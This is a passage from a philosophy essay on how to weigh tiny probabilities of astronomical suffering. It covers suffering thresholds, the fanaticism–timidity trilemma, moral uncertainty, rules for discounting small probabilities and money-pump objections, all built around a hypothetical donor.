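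Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, reply that moral constraints protect individual people, not groups, so we shouldn't add up risks to different people. Huemer objects to this kind of view with the case of a soldier who can end a war either by shooting one man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant, or by destroying one of ten cities, chosen at random, with a million innocent people in each. If the limit is a 10% risk to any one innocent person, the soldier has to destroy a city, because each resident's risk is exactly 10%.

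Aboodi and colleagues defend rules about how we may treat people. The same approach would be disastrous for someone who wants to prevent s-risks. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's example, 10²⁵ of 10³⁵ beings are unhappy. If all were equally likely to suffer, each would face a risk of one in 10 billion. If we ignored individual risks below one in a million, nobody's risk would count, even if the catastrophe were certain.

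The debate is still open. *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) argues that lexical theories can guide us satisfactorily under risk, and Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, defends moral constraints with formal results for different types of theory. But a defender who adopts a probability cut-off to escape fanaticism can no longer say that probabilities don't matter, because the donor would have to show that her 10⁻⁸ is above the cut-off.

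Huemer himself recommends a finite weight. If a reason has weight *W* when we are certain that it applies, it has weight *p* × *W* when it has probability *p* of applying. The donor reasoned this way at *w* = 1,000.

### Mogensen's argument for a threshold

The problem of risk might seem a good enough reason to reject thresholds. But Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, shows that one follows from five premises that many people would find plausible:

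1. For any two populations, one is at least as good as the other.
2. If one population is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third.
3. Adding the same people to two populations never changes which is better.
4. Some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living.
5. However many good lives we add to a population, we make it worse if we also add enough lives that are not worth living, even if they are only just not worth living.

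Call a life that is only just not worth living a lousy life, and suppose that 10 billion tortured lives are worse than any number of lousy ones. If a single tortured life were no worse than 1,000 lousy lives, then two tortured lives would be no worse than 2,000 lousy ones, by premises 2 and 3. Continuing in this way, 10 billion tortured lives would be no worse than 10 trillion lousy ones, which contradicts our supposition. The same reasoning works for any other number in place of 1,000. So, by premise 1, a single tortured life is worse than any number of lousy lives.

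If we add a trillion wonderful lives to the world, then by premise 5, also adding some number of lousy lives would make the whole addition bad. Replacing those lousy lives with one tortured life makes the result even worse. So a trillion wonderful lives cannot make up for one tortured life, and neither can any larger number.

Mogensen doesn't claim that we should accept this conclusion, and he doubts that our intuitions support it directly. In Ursula Le Guin's story about the city of Omelas, everyone's happiness depends on the misery of one child, and readers often sympathise with the citizens who walk away. Mogensen thinks this is because the city wrongs the child, not because no amount of happiness could outweigh her suffering. He then imagines that she lives in a distant country and that her suffering does nothing for Omelas, though saving her would destroy the city's happiness. In that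 case, he no longer feels that the city's happiness must be given up.

Anyone who gives intense suffering a finite weight already rejects premise 4. On that view, enough mild suffering can be worse than extreme suffering. For example, if a tortured life counts a billion times as much as a lousy one, 10 billion tortured lives are still less bad than 10²⁰ lousy ones. This is a version of the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, which many find very hard to believe. It matters for s-risks because a large enough civilisation might contain that many lives.

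Mogensen thinks the other ways to avoid the conclusion have serious drawbacks or help only a little. He cannot take rejecting premise 2 seriously. Without premise 3, whether it is good to have children might depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. He finds rejecting premise 1 more plausible, but that still leaves the weaker conclusion that no number of good lives can make up for some larger number of tortured ones. One could also reject premise 5 by holding that some lives are so good that adding them justifies any number of lousy ones.

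Mogensen thinks the most serious problem with accepting the threshold is that it seems to make extinction desirable. Someone in the future will almost certainly live a tortured life, so it would apparently be better if nobody else were ever born. He gives two reasons why this problem isn't decisive. A ranking of populations doesn't settle what we ought to do, and we may have other reasons to preserve humanity. We could also set the threshold at suffering so terrible that we can't be sure anyone will ever experience it.

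However, if we set the threshold that high, we need to know how to treat a small chance of crossing it. Mogensen sets Huemer's objection aside because it applies to premise 4 as much as to the conclusion. His argument therefore doesn't change Huemer's three options or their drawbacks.

### Suffering-focused views without a threshold

Suffering can be given priority without a threshold. A large but finite *w* is enough, and two other views prioritize s-risks over future happiness without giving extra weight to intensity.

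One is the asymmetry in population ethics, on which it is bad to create unhappy people but neither good nor bad to create happy ones. On this view, the rival's 10⁹ happy years count in full if they belong to people who will exist anyway, and otherwise not at all. The rival wins in the first case, and the s-risk programme wins in the second, even at *w* = 1. Most people may not share this view, since the participants in Caviola and colleagues' experiment thought that adding a happy person made the world better.

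The other is classical negative utilitarianism, on which happiness counts for nothing and the best outcome is the one with the least total suffering. It has no threshold, because enough small pains can outweigh torture. But avoiding even the slightest chance of a small pain takes priority over any amount of happiness, so the view looks fanatical to anyone who values happiness. It also implies that we should end all sentient life at once if we could. Many philosophers treat that as a decisive objection, though Mogensen notes that Simon Knutsson has questioned it.

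Neither view makes the donor's task any easier if the rival prevents equally severe suffering today.

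## What it costs to refuse long-shot bets against suffering

The donor still has to decide whether a 10⁻⁸ chance of preventing 10¹⁵ years of severe suffering is worth more than the certainty of preventing 10⁵. A critic who calls the long shot fanatical assumes that we can refuse such bets without giving up anything important. Several philosophers have argued that refusing them no matter how high the stakes also commits us to conclusions that are very hard to believe.

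### Fifty thousand small steps

Suppose you face a year of severe suffering for certain. A devil offers to replace it with a 99.9% chance of ten years. This is a terrible trade, since the suffering would last ten times as long and is almost as likely. He then offers a 99.8% chance of 100 years, and keeps making offers, each time multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every offer looks worse than the one before. After 50,000 offers, you would face 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years of suffering with a probability below 10⁻²¹. If each offer is worse than the last, this gamble is worse than the original year of suffering, and you should choose that year to avoid a risk that will almost certainly never materialize.

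Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, describe the problem using years of happy life and note that it also arises with years of suffering. You can accept the conclusion, which is negative fanaticism. You can say that at some step the slightly lower probability makes up for the extra suffering, no matter how much is added, which is negative timidity. Or you can give up transitivity, the principle that if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C. Then all 50,000 steps could make things worse without the last gamble being worse than the first year.

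The particular numbers don't matter. Unless a slight fall in probability can sometimes outweigh any increase in suffering, we can get from certainty to any probability above zero in a finite number of steps, each worse than the last. People have tried to avoid fanaticism by ignoring very small probabilities, capping how much an outcome's badness can count, and changing how we weigh risk, but any such view that succeeds and keeps transitivity has to be timid. Beckstead and Thomas say little about giving up transitivity. They aren't inclined to do so, but they think the paradox makes it fair to take the idea more seriously.

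Beckstead and Thomas find both the positive and negative forms of fanaticism and timidity hard to believe, but they think their arguments count especially against negative timidity. The simplest explanation for negative timidity would be that suffering matters less and less as it adds up. Bernard Williams gave a classic defence of a similar view about extra years of happy life. Beckstead and Thomas doubt his view, and find it even less plausible that further years of a bad life become less bad. A negatively timid person also takes extraordinary risks, because she will sometimes accept a far larger disaster in exchange for a very slightly lower chance of disaster.

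Their next argument breaks a timid choice into smaller steps. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of switching on, and will torture 1,000 people if it does. A negatively timid view might imply that this is no better than a 9.9% chance of any larger number of victims. The first alteration makes the machine torture 10,000 people when it switches on, except that 1% of the time it malfunctions and tortures only 999. This is clearly worse, because if the machine switches on, it will almost certainly torture ten times as many people, and at best one fewer. The second makes it torture 100,000 people, or 998 if it malfunctions, which is worse again. After 1,000 such alterations, a malfunctioning machine harms nobody, and there is a 9.9% chance that the machine tortures 10¹⁰⁰³ people. If every alteration made things worse, the final machine is worse than the original, and the timid view is mistaken.

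In a *Summary* of the paper, Tomi Francis grants that some timidity about one's own life may not seem so bad. Timidity is much harder to defend when we are choosing for others, as we always are with s-risks.

### Suffering in a distant galaxy

Timidity also makes our choices depend on people we cannot affect. Suppose there is a 10% chance that 1,000 people in a distant galaxy will suffer terribly, whatever we do. If we choose option X, 10¹⁵ people on Earth will suffer if and only if the distant people do. If we choose option Y, there is a one-in-10-trillion chance that 1,000 people on Earth will suffer, and only if the distant people don't.

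| Number of people who suffer | 10% chance | 1-in-10-trillion chance | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the distant galaxy | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Here, if we choose X | 10¹⁵ | 0 | 0 |
| Here, if we choose Y | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Everywhere, if we choose X | 10¹⁵ + 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Everywhere, if we choose Y | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

If we consider only what happens here, X is obviously worse, because it is a trillion times as likely to do harm and would harm a trillion times as many people. But if we count everyone, Y gives a slightly more than 10% chance that 1,000 people suffer, while X gives a 10% chance that vastly more do. A negatively timid view implies, for some numbers like these, that the slightly lower probability makes up for all the extra victims, so X is no worse than Y.

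If the distant galaxy were empty, the same view could imply that X is worse. So before deciding whether to prevent enormous suffering on Earth, a timid person might have to find out whether far fewer people are in danger in a place she can never reach. Beckstead and Thomas accept that distant events might modestly affect what we should choose, but they find this degree of dependence deeply troubling.

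### The ancient Indus Valley

Wilkinson (2020) argues in *In defense of fanaticism* that people who reject fanaticism must also disagree with what they know they would think if they learned more. His example is the ancient Indus Valley. Archaeologists began work there centuries later than in Egypt, so we are very unsure how good or bad people's lives were. His argument concerns gains, but it has a counterpart for losses.

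If negative fanaticism is false, then for some sure loss and some tiny probability, a gamble with that probability of disaster is no worse than the sure loss, however large the disaster. Both the sure loss and the disaster would add to the total amount of suffering in history, which includes whatever happened in the Indus Valley. A small sure loss can push this total past a given level only if the total was already just short of it, while a huge disaster can do so from much further away. If we are uncertain enough about the past and the disaster is large enough, then for every level, the gamble is more likely than the sure loss to take the total past it. The sure loss then stochastically dominates the gamble, so the gamble is worse.

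Suppose archaeologists then discover exactly how much people suffered in the Indus Valley. Whatever they find, a known amount of ancient suffering shouldn't affect a choice between two options today, so we have to return to the original verdict that the gamble is no worse than the sure loss. Someone who rejects negative fanaticism therefore knows what she would conclude after years of research, but has to conclude the opposite until somebody does it. Wilkinson finds this far more absurd than fanaticism.

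He also doubts that we should trust the feeling that fanaticism is absurd, since people are poor judges of small probabilities. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a 1-in-100 chance of being a false match as when the chance was one in a million. In other studies, many people thought an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk, and some would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. People who treat 1% as zero may well also find it absurd to act on risks that deserve their attention, though these mistakes don't show that a probability of 10⁻²¹ should ever decide what we do.

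### Russell's reply

The argument about distant galaxies seems to rest on Separability, Russell's name for the principle that adding the same distant events to two options never changes which is better. Russell shows that this principle conflicts with stochastic dominance. Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism* gives a short version of the proof, which works equally well for suffering.

It uses the St. Petersburg game, an old puzzle about a gamble with no upper limit on its prizes. In this version, we flip a coin until it lands heads. Two people suffer if that takes one flip, and the number doubles with every further flip. Whether we play at all depends on a single toss of another coin. In a gamble called Heads, we play only if this other coin lands heads, and in one called Tails, only if it lands tails. If we don't play, nobody suffers. The two gambles are equally bad, because they give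 the same chance of every possible number of victims.

Suppose a distant galaxy faces Heads, and the same coins determine what happens there and here. If we choose Heads too, either both places play and get the same result, or neither plays. If we choose Tails, exactly one place plays. The table gives the probability of each total.

| Victims in both places | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
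| We choose Heads | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | … |
| We choose Tails | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | … |

The only difference is that Heads gives an even chance of no victims where Tails gives an even chance of two, so Tails is worse. But the two gambles were equally bad on their own, and we added the same distant gamble to each. So if stochastic dominance is right, distant events can change how two gambles compare.

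Russell thinks stochastic dominance is very hard to give up. One could keep both principles by denying that a large enough change in one galaxy can always make up for a change in another. But he says that, given some further assumptions, this denial would imply that fanaticism is false.

The contradiction depends on gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes. If we apply Separability only to gambles with finitely many, it is consistent with stochastic dominance and still supports fanaticism. Russell asks why anyone would accept only this restricted version. If distant events are irrelevant because we cannot affect them, they should be irrelevant however many outcomes a gamble has. Beckstead and Thomas rely on particular cases and don't claim that the general principle is true, but Russell thinks we should trust our judgement about those cases much less once we know the principle behind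 them fails. This is a fair point, but the timid verdict about X and Y is still just as hard to accept.

The Indus Valley argument has a similar weakness. It relies on the assumption that if one option would be no worse than another whatever we learned, it is no worse now. Fanaticism contradicts this. It implies that for any loss, there is a second so large that a one-half chance of it is worse than the first, a third so large that a one-quarter chance of it is worse than the second, and so on. A gamble that combines these chances is worse than every one of its possible outcomes.

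If two such gambles depend on separate coins, and the numbers of victims are slightly larger in the second, then the second gamble is worse. But once we learn how the second turned out, its number of victims is finite, and the first gamble, still unsettled, is worse than that. So whatever we learned, we would conclude that the second gamble is no worse than the first, although we now judge it worse. A fanatic can't use this principle against her opponents, because she has to reject it too.

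Russell then looks for a weaker principle that a fanatic can accept. He considers the sure-thing principle, on which if two options are equally good when some event doesn't happen, the one that is better when it does happen is better overall. Together with several other assumptions, including that known distant facts are irrelevant, this implies that positive or negative fanaticism is true, but not which. A critic of prioritizing s-risks could therefore accept the result by being fanatical only about good outcomes.

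In practice the opposite combination may be more tempting. Suppose someone thinks that each additional happy life adds half as much value as the one before, so total value never rises above a fixed limit. If she also wants her choices never to depend on a known distant population, she has to continue the same pattern below zero, making each additional miserable life twice as bad as the one before. She would then think a one-in-a-million chance of 20 miserable lives worse than one miserable life for certain. Avoiding positive fanaticism in this way makes her a far more extreme negative fanatic than someone who multiplies numbers by probabilities.

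In the same 2023 paper, Wilkinson accepts that the original argument about distant events is unsound, but he maintains that a careful version has defensible premises and remains compelling. Russell considers the debate unstable because plausible general principles count against fanaticism, while restricted versions of them support it. Neither Separability nor the principle about learning more provides a clean proof that we must be fanatics. But Beckstead and Thomas's trilemma relies on neither, so anyone who rejects fanaticism still has to accept timidity or give up transitivity.

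### What fanaticism costs

In *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, Kosonen (2022) imagines that Satan offers Pascal a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, Satan will create an enormous number of happy planets. If it lands tails, everyone on Earth will suffer excruciating pain for 50 years, and then Satan will return with the same offer. Even if humanity accepts all 20 million offers before the Sun makes life on Earth impossible, the chance that the coin ever lands heads is one in a googolplex (10 to the power 10¹⁰⁰). Satan promises enough happy planets to make up for the tiny chance, so Pascal accepts, and humanity is almost certain to spend a billion years in agony.

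Pascal's mistake, if it is one, is positive fanaticism. But a negative fanatic would accept the same billion years of agony to remove an equally small chance of something sufficiently worse. Someone who adopts negative fanaticism because she cares about suffering could still end up choosing a vast amount of certain suffering.

A fanatic also has to accept that some gambles are worse than every one of their own possible outcomes. She would trade such a gamble for any one of its outcomes, even though the gamble is certain to give her one of them. Beckstead and Thomas show that she must reject one of two principles that seem obvious: that an option is worse than another if it is worse than every possible outcome of the other, and that an option is at least as bad as another if it turns out at least as badly whatever happens. The main timid theories they examine can keep both.

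Infinite suffering creates another problem for the negative fanatic. She thinks that for any finite amount of suffering and any probability above zero, there is a finite disaster so bad that risking it at that probability is worse than the first amount for certain. Infinite suffering at the same probability must be at least as bad as that risk, so she has to think that any chance of infinite suffering is worse than any finite amount for certain. Given one further plausible assumption, she must always prefer the option with the lower chance of infinite suffering, no matter how much finite suffering it involves.

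This threatens both the case for prioritizing s-risks and the case against it. S-risks involve finite suffering, so to a fanatic of this kind even the worst of them would matter less than a tiny change in the probability of infinite suffering. Beckstead and Thomas think that, for all we know about the universe, infinite amounts of value are possible, and that it is hard to claim our actions have no effect at all on their probability. We might have to devote everything to changing that probability, or we might have no idea what to do.

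They suggest that the practical difference may be smaller than it looks, because a flourishing civilisation would probably do well by both finite and infinite standards. A similar reply might work for suffering if the institutions that prevent finite catastrophes also make infinite ones less likely. But the reasons for acting would still be peculiar. A fanatic's main reason not to smoke might be that she could live long enough for someone to discover how to give her infinite value, and avoiding lung cancer would matter relatively little. Likewise, the donor's main reason to prevent 10¹⁵ years of suffering might be that doing so could make infinite suffering less likely, rather than the 10¹⁵ years themselves.

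### A small credence in a fanatical theory

These costs might persuade someone that fanaticism is probably false, but on one popular account of moral uncertainty, she would still have to act as a fanatic.

Suppose that each moral theory she takes seriously ranks options by expected utility, where utility is a number that represents how good or bad an outcome is according to that theory. Suppose that her own preferences have the same form, and that she never goes against the theories when they all agree. If they all imply that one option is at least as good as another, she doesn't prefer the other, and if at least one of them also implies that it is strictly better, she prefers it. A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi then implies that her own utilities are a weighted sum of the theories' utilities:

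*u* = *a*₁*u*₁ + *a*₂*u*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*u*ₙ,

where every weight *a* is above zero. If one theory puts no limit on how bad suffering can be, and the others also count suffering as bad, the sum has no limit either. A tiny weight doesn't help. With a weight of one in a billion, a disaster need only be a billion times worse by that theory's standard to have the same effect. So if she gives any credence at all to a negatively fanatical theory, she must be a negative fanatic herself.

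Beckstead and Thomas don't think this argument settles the matter, because we can equally well treat it as an objection to using expected utility for moral uncertainty. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman propose instead that the donor should follow the theory she finds most likely. Other philosophers, such as Brian Weatherson, doubt that there are any interesting rules about how to act under moral uncertainty. The argument also gives the donor no particular reason to put suffering first, because it works for positive fanaticism too. A small credence in a theory on which happy lives add value without limit would make her pursue tiny chances of utopia.

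### What remains of the charge

If fanaticism is defensible, we can't refute the case for s-risks just by showing that it depends on a tiny probability. A critic who would refuse a long shot whatever the stakes has to either be timid about suffering or give up transitivity, and needs to explain why that is easier to accept than fanaticism.

One way to be timid is to hold that stochastic dominance is the only requirement on choices under risk. Russell points out that on this view, a fanatical gamble is often neither better nor worse than the safe option. The donor then wouldn't be wrong to fund the s-risk programme, but she couldn't tell anyone else that it must take priority.

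Accepting fanaticism wouldn't prove that suffering risks must take priority, either, because the catastrophe might still not be bad enough. The devil's offers look so bad because each one multiplies the suffering by ten. If we instead cut the probability by 0.1% at a time, it takes about 18,400 steps to get from 10⁵ years of suffering for certain to a 10⁻⁸ chance of 10¹⁵ years, and each step increases the suffering by only about 0.125%. It is far from obvious that such a step makes things worse, and we can deny that it does without being timid. For example, if the badness of suffering increased with the square root of its duration, it would have no limit, but the expected badness would be about 316 for 10⁵ years for certain and about 0.3 for a 10⁻⁸ chance of 10¹⁵ years. A donor who believed this and went by expected badness would be a negative fanatic, but she would still fund the rival.

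## Rules that ignore very small probabilities

Beckstead and Thomas leave three choices: fanaticism, timidity or giving up transitivity. The most direct form of timidity is probability discounting, which treats any small enough probability as zero. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed it in 1714 for the St. Petersburg game. In the version for money, a coin is flipped until it lands heads, and the prize starts at $2 and doubles with each further flip. The expected prize is infinite, but hardly anyone would pay a fortune to play. Bernoulli argued that very improbable cases "must be neglected and counted for nulls", however much they add to the expectation. If we ignore every prize with a probability below one in a million, the game is worth about $19.

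Two philosophers have revived the idea. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, argues that we should discount very small probabilities to zero whatever is at stake, because people who maximise expected utility will sometimes make needless choices that almost certainly ruin them. N. J. J. Smith's *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?* (2014) deals with the Pasadena game, a relative of the St. Petersburg game whose expected value is undefined. According to Kosonen, Smith holds that discounting is permissible but never required, and that when a choice has finitely many possible outcomes, we may set the threshold below all their probabilities. A critic therefore can't use Smith's view to show that the donor must ignore her 10⁻⁸ chance of preventing a catastrophe, and would need a rule closer to Monton's.

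### Where to put the threshold

The naturalist Buffon set the threshold at 1 in 10,000 because that was the chance that a man of 56 would die within a day, and reasonable people ignore that risk. (This amounts to about 3.6% a year, so his reasoning would give a lower threshold wherever men of 56 now die at a lower rate.) Condorcet used the difference between two risks rather than a single risk. He chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between the chances that a man of 47 and a man of 37 would die within a day, because he thought nobody would worry about it.

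Monton's threshold is about 1 in 2 quadrillion. According to Kosonen, he bases it on treating 50 tails in a row as impossible. The probability of 50 tails in 50 fair coin flips is about 1 in 1.1 quadrillion, slightly above his threshold. He thinks each person may choose a threshold "within reason", but that one half would be irrational and some astronomically small thresholds would be unreasonable.

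Buffon's threshold is 200 billion times Monton's, and the donor's probability of 10⁻⁸ lies between them. She would ignore it under Buffon's threshold but not under Monton's, so telling her to ignore tiny probabilities is not enough without a threshold.

### Dividing up the outcomes

We also need to know what the probability threshold applies to. The simplest version, which Kosonen calls naive discounting, applies it to outcomes. We remove every outcome whose probability is below the threshold, scale up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and then calculate expected value as usual.

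The result depends on how finely we describe the outcomes. Suppose the donor's 1% risk of catastrophe is spread evenly over a century, so the chance that it begins on any particular day is about 1 in 3.7 million. If she treats each day's catastrophe as a separate outcome and uses a threshold of one in a million, she will ignore all of them. She could group outcomes that are equally bad, but a catastrophe that begins a day later may involve slightly more or less suffering, so the outcomes might still be separate.

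*Some thoughts on fanaticism*, an essay defending probability discounting, proposes first combining similar outcomes, such as those whose values are within a factor of ten of each other. That would restore the full 1%. It would also prevent an unlikely, enormous prize from counting merely because we averaged it with an unlikely, modest one. But the essay concedes that this method fails if there are two million equally likely outcomes, each 100 times as valuable as the last. None is similar enough to combine with another, so a threshold of one in a million removes them all. The essay replies that expected value gives no sensible answer in that case either.

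Kosonen prefers a version called tail discounting. We rank the possible outcomes from worst to best, then remove a total probability equal to the threshold from each end. Describing an outcome in more detail doesn't change the ranking, so the donor can't get the catastrophe ignored by dividing it into days. Tail discounting applies the earlier deletion test to both ends and uses it as a decision rule.

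### The donor's two answers

Suppose the donor adopts a threshold of one in a million. In her original case, where every catastrophe is equally bad, the probability of catastrophe is about 0.01 whether or not she funds the programme, which is far above the threshold. If she uses naive discounting and counts the catastrophe as one outcome, the programme is still worth 10⁷ units. If she uses tail discounting, she removes a probability of one in a million from the bad end under either option. The two options still differ by 10⁻⁸ in the probability of catastrophe, so the programme is worth 10⁷ units to within a few parts per million, or about 100 times as much as the rival.

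The donor gets the opposite answer if she applies the same threshold to what her action might change. There are three possibilities: a catastrophe happens whatever she does, no catastrophe happens whatever she does, or a catastrophe happens unless she funds the programme. Kosonen calls these possibilities "states" and calls the rule of ignoring improbable ones "state discounting". The third state has a probability of only 10⁻⁸. Once she ignores it, the programme is worth nothing, except perhaps as a tie-breaker, and she should fund the rival.

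| Threshold | Catastrophe (1 in 100) | Programme makes the difference (1 in 100 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon, 1 in 10,000 | Counts | Ignored |
| Condorcet, 1 in 144,768 | Counts | Ignored |
| One in a million | Counts | Ignored |
| Monton, 1 in 2 quadrillion | Counts | Counts |

So at three of the four thresholds, her choice depends on whether she discounts outcomes or differences. State discounting is much closer to the critic's complaint that she will almost certainly achieve nothing, but it gives strange results when a programme might backfire.

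Two of the programmes in the earlier table both reduce the risk by 10⁻⁸ overall. One can only help, but the donor ignores it because its chance of helping is below her threshold. The other has about a 1-in-1,000 chance of averting the catastrophe and an almost equal chance of causing it. Both chances are above her threshold, so she counts the programme's full value of 10⁷ units and prefers it to the rival. She would therefore reject a harmless programme and fund a dangerous one with the same net effect. If the chance of averting the catastrophe were 1.01 in a million and the chance of causing it were 0.99 in a million, only the first would be above her threshold. She would count the benefit, ignore the harm, and value the programme at about 50 times its expected value.

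State discounting can also lead her in a circle. Kosonen's example uses an unrealistically high threshold of 2%. One charity saves two lives and leaves the risk of catastrophe at 5%. A second saves nobody now but lowers the risk to 3%, and a third saves one life and lowers it to 4%. If we compare them two at a time:

- The second beats the first, because a difference of two percentage points counts.
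- The first beats the third, because a difference of one point doesn't count, and two lives are better than one.
- The third beats the second, because the one-point difference again doesn't count, and one life is better than none.

We could avoid the circle by comparing each option only with doing nothing. But Kosonen shows that if we then group states by how much is at stake in them, we can prefer an option that never turns out better than another and sometimes turns out worse.

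### Does discounting undermine concern for the far future?

Kosonen (2023), in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, argues that discounting small probabilities does not undermine longtermism and replies to three arguments that it does. Most of her examples concern human extinction, and her replies work less well for s-risks.

One argument is that the catastrophes are too unlikely to count. Kosonen cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk of existential catastrophe in the next 100 years at 1 in 6, far above any threshold in the table. The nearest equivalent for s-risks is Baumann's 1 in 1,000, still ten times Buffon's threshold.

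Kosonen adds that under tail discounting, extinction would count even if it were extremely unlikely. Some futures would be better than extinction and others worse, and neither kind is very improbable, so extinction lies somewhere in the middle of the ranking. This reply does not apply to the worst s-risks, which lie at the bottom. An outcome there counts only if the probability of something at least as bad is above the threshold. In the lopsided version of the donor's case, a threshold of one in a million excludes the outcome that her priority depended on, so tail discounting favors the rival. A moderately bad s-risk could still count, however, if the combined probability of it and all worse outcomes is above the threshold.

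The next argument is that the future becomes too small to matter so much if we ignore unlikely possibilities such as space settlement and digital minds. Kosonen replies with the example of a donor who could save 2.5 lives by spending $10,000 on malaria nets. Using the same money to lower the risk of an AI catastrophe by 1 in 10 billion would do more good if at least 25 billion people could be expected to live more than 100 years from now. With a constant population of 11 billion and lives of 80 years, humanity would need an expected future of only 265 years. The corresponding figures are about 900,000 years for preventing pandemics and about 600 million years for detecting asteroids.

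An ordinary future on Earth can be large enough to make extinction a great loss but may not be large enough to contain an s-risk. For the programme to match its rival, the catastrophe would have to involve 10¹³ years of severe suffering. If it affected only humans, 11 billion people would have to suffer severely without a break for about 900 years. Animal suffering could raise the total much faster, but much of the case for s-risks relies on settling space or creating artificial minds. Another of Kosonen's points supports that part of the case better. She thinks it would be overconfident to be nearly certain that neither will happen, since we know of no reason why they should be physically impossible.

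The third argument is that one person's chance of making a difference is too small to count. In the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen calls this the strongest of the three. She replies with a case in which there are many asteroid defences, but nobody launches any of them because each would probably fail. If we should consider what the whole group can achieve, the group's chance of preventing a catastrophe is large enough to count. If we shouldn't, discounting small probabilities leads to disaster in cases like the asteroid, which is a strong reason to reject it.

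The same reply can be made for s-risks, but it needs a group that can make an appreciable difference, and Kosonen allows that there may be risks we can't affect even together. The probabilities must also add up. If a googolplex of people all pay Pascal's mugger, the chance that any of them is rewarded remains tiny, because every reward depends on whether he has magical powers. Similarly, the reductions from 100,000 donors like ours add up to 10⁻³ only if each donation contributes separately. If the donations all relied on one theory with a 10⁻⁸ chance of being true, the total would still be at most 10⁻⁸.

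Philosophers have offered several reasons to consider the group. One is that groups may have reasons to act, and their members reasons to do their part. Another is that a person may help to bring about a result even when it doesn't depend on her. Both ideas fit the asteroid case well, but it is hard to say where the group ends. Suppose thousands of planets each face an asteroid of their own, and each planet's only defence will probably fail. It is almost certain that more planets will survive if all of them try. If that is a reason for us to launch our defence, then what we should do depends on distant events that we can't affect, as it did for the timid person earlier. But if each planet considers only its own chance of success, none may launch, and every planet may be lost.

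### A money pump

With any threshold, a small difference in probability matters enormously if it crosses the threshold. If the threshold is one in a million, the donor would prefer a 1.01-in-a-million chance of preventing one year of suffering to a 0.99-in-a-million chance of preventing 10¹⁵ years. Below the threshold, differences don't matter at all. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, points out that someone who excludes an improbable state will be indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between risking a bad outcome and risking a far worse one. The donor would not care whether a one-in-two-million risk was of 10¹⁵ years of suffering or of 10²⁵.

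Monton suggests reducing probabilities gradually as they approach the threshold, so that chances just above it count for almost nothing. This removes the sudden jump, and *Some thoughts on fanaticism* endorses the result that anything below the threshold is worthless. But the gradual reduction doesn't answer Barrington's objection.

A different problem arises when people make several choices in a row. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* describes a money pump as a situation in which people pay for something they could have kept for free, even though they knew in advance what choices they would face. A money pump is meant to show that their preferences are irrational. Kosonen constructs one for people who discount small probabilities, and it also works when the possible outcome is a catastrophe. Here is an example with invented numbers.

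A company will give the donor's charity $10 million tomorrow. There is a 2-in-a-million chance that it will first propose an experiment, which has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe with 10¹⁵ years of severe suffering. If the company proposes the experiment, the donor can veto it, but then the charity gets nothing. Today the company offers to take away her veto if the charity pays it $5.

| | Experiment would cause a catastrophe (0.8 in a million) | Experiment would be harmless (1.2 in a million) | No experiment proposed |
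|---|---|---|---|
| Give up the veto for $5 | Catastrophe | $9,999,995 | $9,999,995 |
| Keep the veto and use it | Nothing | Nothing | $10 million |
| Keep the veto but don't use it | Catastrophe | $10 million | $10 million |

The donor knows that if the company proposes the experiment, she will veto it, since she would then face a 40% chance of catastrophe. So if she keeps the veto, the charity has a 2-in-a-million chance of getting nothing, which is above her threshold and costs the charity $20 in expectation. If she gives up the veto, she ignores the 0.8-in-a-million chance of catastrophe and treats the $9,999,995 as certain. She therefore accepts the offer. With tail discounting, the expected cost of keeping the veto is about $10, and she still accepts.

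She has paid $5 to let the experiment go ahead, which she could have done for free by keeping the veto and not using it. Worse, she has given up her only protection against a risk with an expected disvalue of 8 × 10⁸ years of severe suffering.

This happens because she violates a principle called Independence. If one option is better than another, a chance of the first should be better than an equal chance of the second, all else equal. The donor thinks vetoing the experiment is better than letting it run, but she prefers a 2-in-a-million chance of letting it run to a 2-in-a-million chance of vetoing it.

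Defenders have several answers. The donor could save the $5 by planning today not to use the veto and sticking to her plan. But if the company then proposed the experiment, she would have to let it proceed with a 40% chance of catastrophe. Kosonen says that no reasonable theory recommends such a choice. Alternatively, the donor could choose what looks best at each moment without considering what she will do later. She would then keep the veto today and use it tomorrow, but Kosonen describes a reversed version of the pump that exploits people who choose this way.

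Smith and Monton have answered a similar objection by saying that a person should judge relevantly similar choices together. That helps when she takes the same small risk many times, because the combined risk may exceed the threshold. But the company might propose only one experiment, whose total chance of causing a catastrophe is below the threshold.

Someone might also deny that she loses anything. She will certainly use the veto, so she can't really keep it without using it, and she therefore hasn't paid for something she could have had for free. Kosonen replies that the pump is meant to test her preferences, and those preferences are what make the free option unavailable. Even if the $5 doesn't matter, we still have to explain why someone who wants to prevent suffering would give up the veto.

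Every precise version of the rule may have problems like these. Cibinel (2023) argues that tail discounting and other exact procedures lead either to verdicts much like the fanatic's or to circular preferences, and that letting the threshold vary with the context doesn't help. Kosonen notes that people who maximize expected value and put no limit on value are also vulnerable to money pumps. But those pumps rely on a version of Independence for infinitely many possibilities, whereas the donor gave up her veto in a case with only three.

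## Rules that cap how bad an outcome can count

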